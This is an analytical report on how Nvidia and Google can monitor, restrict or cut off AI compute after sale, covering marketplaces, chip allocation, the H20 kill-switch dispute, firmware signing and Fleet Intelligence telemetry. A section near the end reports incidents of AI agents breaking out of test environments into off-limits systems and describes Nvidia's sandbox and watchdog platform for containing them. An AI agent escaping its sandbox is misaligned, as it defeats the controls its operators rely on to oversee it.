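Oracle will be a different kind of customer because it runs its own cloud. Oracle (2026) announced in October that it would offer TPUs through that cloud, and *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026) gives 2027 as the start date. The TPUs will connect to the rest of Oracle's data centres through Oracle's own network, which includes hardware that keeps tenants separate, according to *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (CBINEWS, 2026). To suspend an Oracle tenant, Google would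 normally have to ask Oracle, just as Nvidia would have to ask CoreWeave.

Google has said little in public about how it will maintain TPUs at these sites. It is not publicly known whether the systems have to contact Google to keep running, who installs new firmware, or whether the software licence ends if the customer falls out with Google. If the software runs from local copies, a customer that Google cut off could keep using its TPUs much as an isolated owner of Nvidia chips can. If the software needs regular permission from Google, the chips could stop working within days or weeks.

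Even with local copies, most customers would find it harder to cope without Google than without Nvidia. Far fewer outside developers work on TPUs than on CUDA, and Google's compiler is closed, so customers couldn't repair it the way AMD owners could repair theirs. A bank that bought a single TPU system, for example, would have few people to ask for help. Anthropic is better placed than most because it employs former Google compiler engineers and can write its own low-level TPU code.

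## Cloud marketplaces, partner status and future supply

Google can stop a TPU tenant's work because it runs the machines. Nvidia mostly leaves running the machines to the clouds that buy its chips, but it keeps other ties to those clouds after the sale. It runs a marketplace that can bring them customers, grants some of them partner status and chooses who gets new chips first. It also rents GPUs back from some clouds and helps to finance others.

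### How a job reaches a machine through Lepton

In May 2025, Nvidia announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace and software platform through which developers can use GPUs from many cloud providers. CoreWeave and Lambda were among the first to take part. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and several European providers soon followed, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia adds AWS, Microsoft Azure to DGX Cloud Lepton marketplace*.

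Nvidia's contracts with these clouds are private, but it publishes instructions for owners who want to connect their own machines, which it calls "bring your own compute" (BYOC). A cloud's machines presumably join in much the same way:

1. An administrator creates a node group, a set of machines with the same type of GPU. The administrator also lists the workspaces, or customer accounts, that may use the group, as Nvidia's *Create BYOC Node Group* explains.
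2. The administrator registers each machine. Nvidia's *Add Machines* offers two ways to do this: running a command that gives Lepton a key to log in, or running one that installs GPUd, a program that monitors the GPUs.
3. Lepton installs the rest of its software on the machine.
4. Lepton tests the machine and, if all is well, marks it as healthy. The machine also has to pass Nvidia's test of how fast its GPUs exchange data.

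The owner gives up some isolation in return. According to Nvidia's *BYOC Requirements*, whoever connects a machine must have full administrator rights on it, turn off automatic software updates and allow all outgoing network traffic. These conditions rule out keeping the machine on an isolated network, where Nvidia couldn't reach it at all.

A developer who wants to train a model packs the training program into a container, which holds everything the program needs to run. They choose a node group, specify how many GPUs they want and submit the job to Lepton, whose scheduler picks the machines. On each machine, a program called kubelet follows the scheduler's instructions and uses another program, containerd, to start the container. A third program, Tailscale, connects the machines through an encrypted private network. The cloud provider supplies the hardware, power and network connection,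 but its staff don't have to do anything when a job arrives.

Lepton measures each GPU's utilization, memory use and temperature. It also tracks each job's status, streams its logs and records what each user does. Nvidia presents these as tools for customers, but because it runs the platform, it can probably also tell which account is using which machines, and how heavily. The logs may also contain the model's name and training progress, which training programs often print. Kubelet normally has full control of its machine, so someone who controlled its instructions could in principle read the job's files too, although Nvidia's contracts may forbid this. Nvidia would normally see none of this when a tenant rents a bare-metal machine from CoreWeave.

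### What a cloud would lose by delisting

If Nvidia removed a cloud provider from Lepton, the provider would stop getting customers through the marketplace. It would keep its GPUs, drivers and direct customers, and could offer the same machines on its own website the next day.

An owner can also leave Lepton by using its "Release" option, which takes a machine out of its node group and removes the software that Lepton installed. The machine is then an ordinary GPU server. Nvidia also offers a "graceful" release, which presumably lets jobs finish first. An abrupt release would probably interrupt any job that had come through Lepton, because it removes the programs that run the container. If Nvidia can release machines itself, it could stop those jobs, but it could not stop the work of tenants on the cloud's other machines.

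A cloud therefore depends on Lepton to the extent that its business comes through the marketplace. For most clouds, that share is probably very small. The only figure Nvidia has given for the marketplace's size is "tens of thousands of GPUs", in June 2025. Even 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, less than 3% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026.

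Lepton was still running in 2026. In January, Nvidia removed the early-access notice from its announcement, and in August the product page was online but had no figure for the marketplace's size. Nvidia seems to have lost some interest in promoting it. On the company's *DGX Cloud* page for developers, the last post with Lepton in its title dates from September 2025. One of the 2026 posts introduces DSX OS, open source software that clouds use to run their own data centres. A cloud that runs DSX OS itself doesn't have to route its customers' jobs through an Nvidia service.

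Lepton may still gain users through Hugging Face, the website where many developers share AI models. Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hugging Face had already planned in 2025 to connect its training service to Lepton. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia could direct many developers to Lepton, and clouds would have more to lose by leaving the marketplace.

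### Suspension where Nvidia is the provider

Nvidia has much more direct power over people who use its own cloud services. Its terms let it suspend a customer's access or terminate the agreement, and it can do either quickly because it controls the accounts. After a suspension, Nvidia can restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

These terms bind only people who accept them, and a tenant who rents Nvidia GPUs directly from CoreWeave never accepts them. So a developer whom Nvidia suspended from Lepton could move to a direct account with one of the same clouds, perhaps within a day, if they had a copy of their data and the cloud had spare GPUs.

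Few outside customers may now depend on Nvidia's own cloud. Nvidia launched DGX Cloud, the service from which Lepton takes its name, in 2023. It rented computers with its own chips from AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, added its software and offered them to companies such as banks and drug makers. According to The Decoder, the technology news site The Information reported that demand stayed low, partly because other clouds were cheaper, and that Nvidia would use DGX Cloud mainly for its own research. Nvidia denied changing its strategy, and Alexis Black Bjorlin, an Nvidia executive, said the service was fully booked and would keep growing.

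A later reorganisation fits The Information's account better. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort*, Nvidia moved the DGX Cloud team into its engineering department to develop AI models and test new chips. The article also gives a commercial reason, which is that a public cloud would have put Nvidia in competition with its biggest customers. Nvidia would have to take business from those customers if it wanted the power to suspend more of the people who use its chips.

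### Partner status and the queue for new chips

Smaller clouds often want Nvidia's endorsement. Nvidia runs a programme for them called Nvidia Cloud Partners, part of its wider Partner Network, and promotes the members to potential customers. A separate scheme, Exemplar Cloud, concerns performance. Nvidia says that clusters built from identical systems can train models at materially different speeds, so a tenant may value a sign that a cloud has set up its machines well.

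A cloud that lost its partner status would lose publicity and perhaps some technical help. There is no sign that Nvidia's drivers or firmware check whether an operator is a partner, so the cloud's GPUs should run as before. The loss could still frighten customers or lenders, especially if they took it as a hint that the cloud would have trouble getting more chips.

For most operators, the supply of new chips matters more than partner status. When Lepton launched, the Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate said in TechTarget's *Nvidia AI platform for cloud GPU providers widens supply* that "demand far exceeds supply". Nvidia's commitments to suppliers later rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter of 2026. But some operators still get each new generation before others. In August 2026 Nvidia named five clouds that already had racks of its latest generation, Vera Rubin: CoreWeave, Google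 Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

A cloud benefits from getting the newest chips early because tenants who want them have few other places to go. A cloud that gets them six months later has to compete with established rivals, and its older GPUs have become less attractive in the meantime. Nvidia doesn't publish a formula for who gets chips first. The order could reflect favouritism, but it could also reflect who ordered early, who can pay and who has a building with enough power and cooling. This uncertainty probably helps Nvidia, because a cloud that doesn't know what would move it down the queue has a reason to avoid annoying Nvidia in any way.

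### Fewer approved customers in Asia

In 2026 Nvidia used its control of supply against smuggling. The US government had been pressing it to do more, and at the end of May officials issued guidance to stop shipments of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese companies outside China. The best American chips may have been reaching Chinese AI companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia (Freifeld, 2026, *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*).

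In July the *Financial Times*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian customers that had passed tougher checks, and that more than half of its previously authorised customers had failed to get on it. Neoclouds did particularly badly, according to a Reuters summary published in The Standard as *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Nobody has published the number of companies on either list, so it is unclear how many were left off.

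Nvidia had spent the previous few months checking buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more closely, sending out inspectors and phoning customers to confirm that their businesses were genuine (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Such checks can expose a shell company with no data centre. They are less useful against a real cloud provider that secretly rents chips to a banned customer, because the building, staff and machines would all look normal.

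Companies that failed the review lost their authorisation to buy Nvidia's AI chips, but they could change their practices and apply again. There is no report that Nvidia did anything to the chips these companies already had. Letting them reapply matters because a customer that Nvidia had permanently rejected would have no further reason to follow its rules.

The cuts could also lose Nvidia business. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* described South East Asia as one of the fastest-growing markets for AI infrastructure, and rejected customers there may turn to another chipmaker. In India, Singal's *New rules of AI chip access* (2026) described the list as a sign that responsibility for closing loopholes was spreading from governments to chipmakers. This gives a company in California considerable say over which Asian businesses can build AI data centres, and a rejected buyer has no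 obvious court or regulator to appeal to.

A broader halt followed in November. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro were among the server makers told to stop, according to Morales's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). Data centres in the four countries would need American export licences to get their GPUs.

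The November halt seems to have come more from Washington than from Nvidia. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that it was meant to stop Chinese access to AI technology in those countries. At the time, American authorities were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of shipping restricted chips to China, and CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reported that lawmakers were asking whether Nvidia itself had skirted export rules. A company under that kind of scrutiny has little freedom to keep supplying a customer it trusts.

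Both measures worked through the supply chain. Nvidia told server makers what not to ship, but the instruction did not cover servers already running in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore. A Chinese tenant already using one of those servers could keep using it after the halt unless the operator or a government intervened.

### Clouds that Nvidia pays

Nvidia also rents its chips back from the clouds that buy them. It spent around $13 billion doing this with AWS and other major clouds, according to The Decoder, and resold some of the capacity to companies such as the drug maker Amgen. In a separate deal, it leased 18,000 GPUs for $1.5 billion over four years, or about $2.40 per GPU per hour if they run continuously.

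These deals have grown quickly. Nvidia's multi-year cloud agreements totaled $26 billion, up from $12.6 billion, according to a copy of its November 2025 financial commentary hosted by Boardroom Alpha. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* gives a total of $29 billion by the following summer.

Nvidia finances its customers in other ways too. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, counted $101 billion of Nvidia's money in shares of AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. He also found that Nvidia was giving customers longer to pay, with the average wait rising from 45 to 60 days.

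| Arrangement | Amount | How Nvidia could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of 18,000 GPUs from one cloud | $1.5 billion over four years | Decline to renew |
| All multi-year cloud agreements, mid-2026 | $29 billion | Rent more from clouds it favours |
| Shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds | $101 billion | Vote its shares, or refuse to invest again |
| Credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Set conditions before agreeing to more |

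Leasing GPUs to Nvidia may help a young cloud company borrow money, as well as earning it rent. Banks lend more readily to a company that has a wealthy customer for four years, and the company can use the loan to buy more GPUs. Nvidia can therefore help decide which neoclouds grow. If Nvidia asked such a company to turn away a certain kind of customer, the company would have strong reasons to agree.

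But once Nvidia has committed the money, it is also at risk. A lease presumably obliges Nvidia to keep paying even if it falls out with the cloud, and a shareholder that ruins a company loses its own investment. If Nvidia has promised to cover a project's debts, it would also lose money if the project failed. Nvidia's influence is therefore greatest just before it signs the next deal. None of these arrangements is known to give it a way to switch off another tenant's machines.

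### Other suppliers and competition law

Some buyers can escape Nvidia's control of supply. A cloud can buy AMD's chips or, in a few cases, get TPUs from Google. A company that only wants computing power can rent Nvidia GPUs from a cloud still in good standing with Nvidia. Buyers can also turn to the grey market. The Next Web reported prices in China of around $1 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, close to double the American list price. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China in the 12 months to May 2026, but the smuggling continued, according to Fortune (2026).

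These alternatives are slow or expensive for a large cloud. Its customers may have written their programs for CUDA, and its contracts with them may specify Nvidia chips, as CoreWeave's do. A grey-market dealer who can find 50 servers probably can't find 5,000, and a public company could hardly record grey-market servers in its accounts.

Competition law limits what Nvidia can demand in return for supply. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, a principle the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), but a company can't use that freedom to create or protect a monopoly. Nvidia could easily defend refusing to supply a cloud provider that fails a smuggling check, but it would be much riskier to refuse one because it also buys from AMD.

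The US Justice Department has reportedly looked into complaints of the second kind. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. It also reported that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia. Nvidia said that it had checked with the department and had not been subpoenaed, and that customers could choose whatever worked best for them. The inquiry reportedly also covered Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares GPUs among users. Nvidia completed that purchase in December 2024. Neither issue appears to have led to a US antitrust suit against Nvidia.

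China's competition authority went further in 2020, when it allowed Nvidia to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and could not make customers buy the two together. In 2022, the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best GPUs to China.

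The Chinese authority opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's antimonopoly law and the conditions of the Mellanox purchase. It did not say which sales or refusals it objected to, and said it would investigate further. In November 2025 the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. No final decision or fine in Nvidia's case appears to have become public since.

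The timing suggests that China used the case as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States, but the conditions were real. A vendor that promises a government fair supply can't freely withhold chips to punish customers in that country, and it may be unable to keep the promise if another government forbids the sale. Nvidia risks much more by breaking American export law than by breaking its commitments to China, so the commitments did little for Chinese buyers who wanted H100s.

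### Supply and control of use

A company that decides who gets new chips can largely decide what a fast-growing cloud does with its old ones. Suppose a neocloud has 20,000 GPUs and expects another 20,000 in even deliveries over the next year. If Nvidia cuts it off, it will have 5,000 fewer GPUs than planned after three months and 10,000 fewer after six. It has probably already promised those GPUs to tenants and borrowed money against the tenants' contracts. A credible threat could therefore make it change its behaviour well before the first missed delivery, as the reported warnings to neoclouds with Chinese tenants were meant to do.

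Only the cloud provider can cut off a tenant, and it may not be able to do so lawfully. CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI only on the grounds listed in their contract, and pressure from Nvidia, its supplier, would be a weak excuse for breaking it. Nvidia also can't punish a cloud provider over a tenant it doesn't know about. Unless the tenant uses a service such as Lepton, Nvidia usually can't see who the tenant is or what it is running.

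An operator that has all the chips it needs is in a much stronger position. A government laboratory with 20,000 GPUs and no plans to expand would lose nothing in the first six months of a cut-off. It could finish the training run it had started and begin another. Nvidia would gain influence only when the laboratory's chips broke down or it wanted a newer generation, which might take years.

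## China's accusation that the H20 contained a kill switch

An operator that already has all the chips it needs has little to fear from Nvidia, unless Nvidia can access the chips remotely. In July 2025 the Chinese government suggested that Nvidia could do this with the H20, its weaker chip for the Chinese market. The alleged kill switch would let someone other than the operator disable the chip remotely through a "backdoor", a hidden way around the normal access controls.

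### Two weeks from approval to accusation

The US government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 but changed its mind in July. Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the chip again and that the government had assured it of licences. On 16 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Beijing that the company had received no new orders yet, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025), but Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Boss Expects US to Move Fast on First H20 China Licenses* (2025) reported that he had plenty of orders to fill. Both could be true if those orders dated from before the April ban. Reuters soon reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, so the company evidently expected more orders.

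On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting material. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said it did so because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were "already mature".

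Neither reason is a technical finding. The regulator published no suspicious code or network traffic, and it named no chip that anyone had shut down. English versions of its statement also differ on what it alleged. In TRT World's (2025) version, Nvidia's chips "have" the mature technologies, and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) described the technologies as built into the H20. The Geopolitechs translation makes a weaker claim, because a company can develop a way to shut down chips without putting it in a product.

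The regulator had better grounds for worrying about future chips. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on restricted chips, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks. The unnamed experts may have included Aarne, Fist and Withers. Their *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the think tank CNAS, argued that leading chips already had many of the features that such controls would need. Engineers could use these features, which include signed firmware and attestation, to build a remote shutdown, but a chip that has them doesn't necessarily have a remote shutdown.

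Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). Some Chinese commentators were cautious about the allegation. Pan Helin, a member of a government advisory committee, discussed what would follow "if" the chips had backdoor risks (CTILS, *Experts*, 2025).

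On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, went further, alleging that Nvidia could shut chips down through a hardware backdoor. The newspaper *People's Daily* had already demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

### What happened to Chinese orders

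The summons carried no penalty, and Geopolitechs thought any fines that might follow would be at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed a seven-week review, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it.

China discouraged buyers without a formal review. By 12 August officials had sent notices to a range of companies advising them against the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Later that month Nvidia told investors it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased, but it sold only about $50 million. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said large orders never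 came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

The backdoor allegation was probably only part of the cause. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and American officials had annoyed many people there by describing the H20 as outdated and therefore safe to sell to China. An unproven security risk gave Beijing an acceptable reason to do what it may have wanted to do anyway. Nvidia still lost sales in the dispute, although nobody had shown that the kill switch existed.

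### Nvidia's case against built-in switches

Nvidia said in a blog post of 5 August 2025, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company was both denying the Chinese allegation and arguing against the American policymakers who wanted such controls.

Nvidia's main argument is that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure. If one command can disable every chip, a hacker who learns to send it can disable them too. Nvidia's GPUs run in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so the damage could go far beyond AI companies. Nvidia argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can bring down the whole system.

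Experience with other remote controls supports this worry. In 2017 Intel disclosed a flaw in Active Management Technology, which lets companies manage their computers remotely. On affected machines, an attacker could pass the password check by sending an empty response. Intel had openly documented the feature and sold it for a legitimate purpose, but the flaw had been in its products for years.

But the argument doesn't rule out every kill switch. A designer could require several organisations to approve a command, or limit how many chips one command can affect. These measures would make a stolen key less dangerous, although they wouldn't help if the code that checks the keys was flawed. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in 2018. Those flaws were accidental and benefited no one, whereas a kill switch would have a purpose, such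 as making smuggled chips useless, which governments could weigh against the risk.

Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The National Security Agency designed the chip and kept its encryption method secret, which prevented proper outside review. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while denying the government access. The project had ended by 1996.

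The Clipper chip is an imperfect precedent for a kill switch. Blaze's discovery helped users escape government control, but it didn't help criminals listen to other people's calls, so it is weak support for Nvidia's claim that a switch would be "a gift to hackers". The potential harm also differs, since a stolen Clipper key would expose private conversations, while a stolen kill-switch key could stop thousands of machines at once.

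Customers avoided the Clipper chip, which had government access built in, and foreign customers had particular reason to avoid it. The H20 dispute suggests the same could happen to accelerators, since Beijing warned companies off the H20 while American location checks were still only a proposal.

People who favour a GPU kill switch point out that phone owners can already locate or wipe a lost phone remotely. Nvidia replies that these are optional software features that the user controls. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

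The distinction is sound, because a switch that protects owners when they control it becomes a threat to them when the seller does. Nvidia later launched its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service. But the car example is less far-fetched than Nvidia implies. Some American lenders fit cars with devices that stop the engine from starting when a borrower misses payments. Borrowers agree to this in the loan contract, often because they can't get a loan otherwise, which shows that consent can mean little when the buyer has no good alternative.

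Nvidia's record is also mixed. Owners of its later RTX 30-series cards had no control over the mining limiter, and vGPU customers can't keep full speed after a licence lapses. Both restrictions came from Nvidia and served its interests, though neither is a remote switch for a whole GPU.

### What an outsider can check

No vendor can fully provide the proof that *People's Daily* asked for, because it is very hard to show that a complex, closed product has no hidden function. Outsiders can partly check for one in several ways.

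| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the machine's network traffic | Contact with an unexpected server | A function that stays silent until a certain date or signal |
| Use attestation | That the chip runs firmware Nvidia signed | What that firmware does |
| Analyse the firmware's machine code | Some hidden functions | Encrypted parts, or code whose purpose isn't obvious |
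| Read the source code with the vendor's permission | How the vendor wrote the firmware to behave | Differences between that code and the file on the chip |
| Examine the silicon under a microscope | Some unexpected circuits in the sample | Small changes among billions of transistors, or in other chips |

Britain tried the source-code approach with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010 a Huawei-funded centre under British government oversight studied the company's code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could give only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had read matched the software running in British networks.

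Outsiders have a better chance of finding a hidden function after someone uses it. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported that trains made by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after a stay at a competitor's workshop. A repair company had hired the researchers because its customers' trains wouldn't start. Newag denied putting such code in its trains. If the researchers are right, the code went unnoticed until it stopped trains.

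China had H20 chips, capable laboratories and a strong motive to find a backdoor, but it published no technical evidence of one, which counts modestly in Nvidia's favour. A reader commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) argues that in a data centre that blocks outside connections, a remote switch would either do nothing or disable the chip because it had lost contact. If H20s were designed to shut down when they lost contact, they would have failed quickly at isolated sites, and there are no reports that they did.

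### A switch that Nvidia could add later

Even if Nvidia's chips contain no kill switch today, as the company says, it could still disable some of them in future. Because it signs their firmware, it could write a version that stops working on a certain date or does not run on certain chips, and hide the change in an update that operators want for its security fixes.

The printer maker HP has done something similar on a smaller scale. On 13 September 2016, many HP printers began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges. HP had put the restriction in the printers' firmware months earlier, set to take effect on that date. After complaints, HP apologised for communicating badly and offered owners firmware without the restriction.

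A vendor's ability to disable chips through a firmware update is weaker than a kill switch because the operator has to install the update. Operators of large clusters tend to test new firmware on a few machines first, so an immediate shutdown would probably alert them before the update spread. A delayed shutdown could reach more chips, but it would take months to prepare, and some operators would still be on older versions. Some chips block a return to older firmware to protect against known flaws, which would also make a harmful update harder to undo.

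Nvidia has strong reasons never to disable its customers' GPUs through firmware. Customers everywhere would stop trusting its updates, and many would look for another supplier. There is no public evidence that it has ever disabled a data-centre GPU this way. But the US government could have different priorities, and Nvidia can't assure foreign buyers that Washington will never order it to do so.

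Nvidia's signing system is already a single point of failure, which complicates the company's argument about such risks. A thief who could sign firmware could prepare a harmful update for a huge number of chips. Someone at each site would still have to install the file, but a remote switch would remove that remaining obstacle.

### The case for open controls

Aarne, Fist and Withers think engineers can build secure controls into chips without secret backdoors. They argue for controls that governments and chipmakers develop openly and test against attackers before relying on them. They see these controls as more precise than broad export bans, because a country could allow sales of a chip while limiting its most dangerous uses.

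*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes a more detailed design, intended to let rivals verify each other's promises about AI without revealing their secrets. A separate processor beside the accelerator would check that the accelerator was used according to agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The design would be open source, so Chinese buyers and US officials could study the same plans.

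Publishing the design would address much of Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors and make outside checks more useful. The design could still contain mistakes, and buyers would still need to know that the factory had followed it. Getting consent is harder, because a company might accept a control that also bound its competitors but has little reason to accept one that only a foreign government could use. The H20 would have been a poor candidate for a scheme that depends on consent, because China had no say in the American proposals.

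### A switch in the customer's hands

In September 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which can stop work on a running machine within milliseconds. The platform is for controlling AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and company databases. Nvidia (2026) said it was responding to recent incidents, reported by several AI companies, in which agents broke out of test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits.

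One of the platform's two parts, OpenShell, is open source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, a separate supervisor program checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy. The policy can let an agent read from a service, for example, but not change anything there. Access is off by default, and the supervisor keeps the real passwords out of the agent's reach.

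The other part, Sentry, is an optional watchdog that runs on a separate chip, Nvidia's BlueField-4 data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic. An agent that took over the main computer would therefore not automatically control Sentry. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, based on Nvidia's announcement, that Sentry can quarantine or stop an agent that exceeds its limits.

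The platform halts the agent but leaves the GPU running, so the model can keep serving other agents. Nvidia doesn't present the platform as a way to stop a training run.

*Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the organisation using the platform sets the limits on its agents. The software enforces them automatically, though people can take part in some decisions. For example, Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, so that staff can approve or reject an agent's request for more access. However, a tenant might not have this control if a cloud provider runs the platform on its behalf.

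Nvidia describes no way for it to stop a customer's agent. It says OpenShell can run on air-gapped machines, so OpenShell doesn't need permission from an Nvidia server. Anyone can also read OpenShell's source code. Nvidia has said less about how Sentry works internally. Nvidia makes the BlueField hardware, so customers will presumably depend on the company for updates, much as GPU owners do.

The platform is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 position, since customers choose to install it and write its rules. It also shows that Nvidia accepts hardware that can cut off a workload, and the security risks this brings, as long as the customer is in charge. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the platform. The market analyst Brad Gastwirth pointed out in Bomey's *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (2026) that running security models alongside agents requires more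 computing, which increases demand for chips.

More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, were working with the platform at its launch. By December, according to Nvidia, companies including IBM, Databricks and Palantir had adopted OpenShell. American companies were thus willing to install a fast off-switch for their own agents a year after Chinese companies received official warnings about one that Nvidia might have controlled.

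## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: from optional to required

Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that monitors data-centre GPUs and helps their owners show which chips they have and where. It was optional when Nvidia previewed it in December 2025. To curb smuggling, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. The service gives Nvidia regular information about chips it has already sold, but it can't disable them.

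### Connecting a machine

Operators install Fleet Intelligence themselves. Two pages of documentation, Nvidia's *Inventory* and Nvidia's *Usage*, describe the process:

1. The operator creates an enrolment token, a temporary password for connecting machines, in its Nvidia account.
2. An administrator installs a program called the agent on each machine.
3. The administrator runs a command that checks for a supported GPU and driver and sends the token to Nvidia's server. The server returns a credential, which the agent uses from then on. The administrator can also label the machine with a "compute zone", such as the name of a data centre.
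4. Within about five minutes the machine appears in the operator's online inventory.

The agent then keeps sending telemetry, which is data about the machine's state and use. This includes each GPU's power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, as well as the computer's memory, network and drivers (Nvidia, 2026). None of this reveals what a model is learning, but utilisation shows how busy a neocloud is, which is sensitive information to give a supplier that also decides who gets new chips. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

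In its post on the general release, Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it reports on the machine without changing its configuration. The agent is open source, so operators can check this, although Nvidia's *RPM Installation* shows that it also needs a proprietary package for managing GPUs. None of the documented commands lets Nvidia slow or stop a chip. Nvidia could write a version that did more, but the operator would have to install it.

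An operator can stop the agent or delete its credential with a single command. The GPUs keep working, but Nvidia receives no more data from the machine. Nvidia can see when the machine last sent data, but not whether it has broken down, lost its connection or been moved to another country.

Bare-metal rental complicates this because the tenant controls the whole computer and could stop the agent too. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes also mention an "out-of-band" collector. It presumably reads the hardware through the server's separate management controller, so it would need no software in the tenant's operating system.

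### Checking a chip's identity

An operator that had sold some of its GPUs to a smuggler could try to falsify the agent's reports, because it controls the computers that send them. Attestation makes this much harder. It relies on a secret key inside the GPU and a certificate through which Nvidia vouches for that key. The check has four steps:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
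2. The GPU signs the measurements. Nvidia's server supplies a random number for each check, so that an operator can't reuse an old answer.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
4. NRAS compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and reports a pass or a fail.

Fleet Intelligence repeats the check every day, and the operator can also request one at any time. A pass is strong evidence that the chip is genuine and runs firmware Nvidia recognises. It doesn't show who is using the chip or provide any information about unenrolled chips.

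Support depends on the chip's generation:

| Generation | Examples | Telemetry | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's latest generation | Yes | Yes |

For an A100 or H100, the service therefore depends on what the operator's own software reports. Hopper chips, including the H100, can use attestation in Nvidia's separate confidential computing system, so Nvidia might be able to extend the check to them. Until it does, Fleet Intelligence offers much weaker evidence about the older chips that smugglers have been moving for years.

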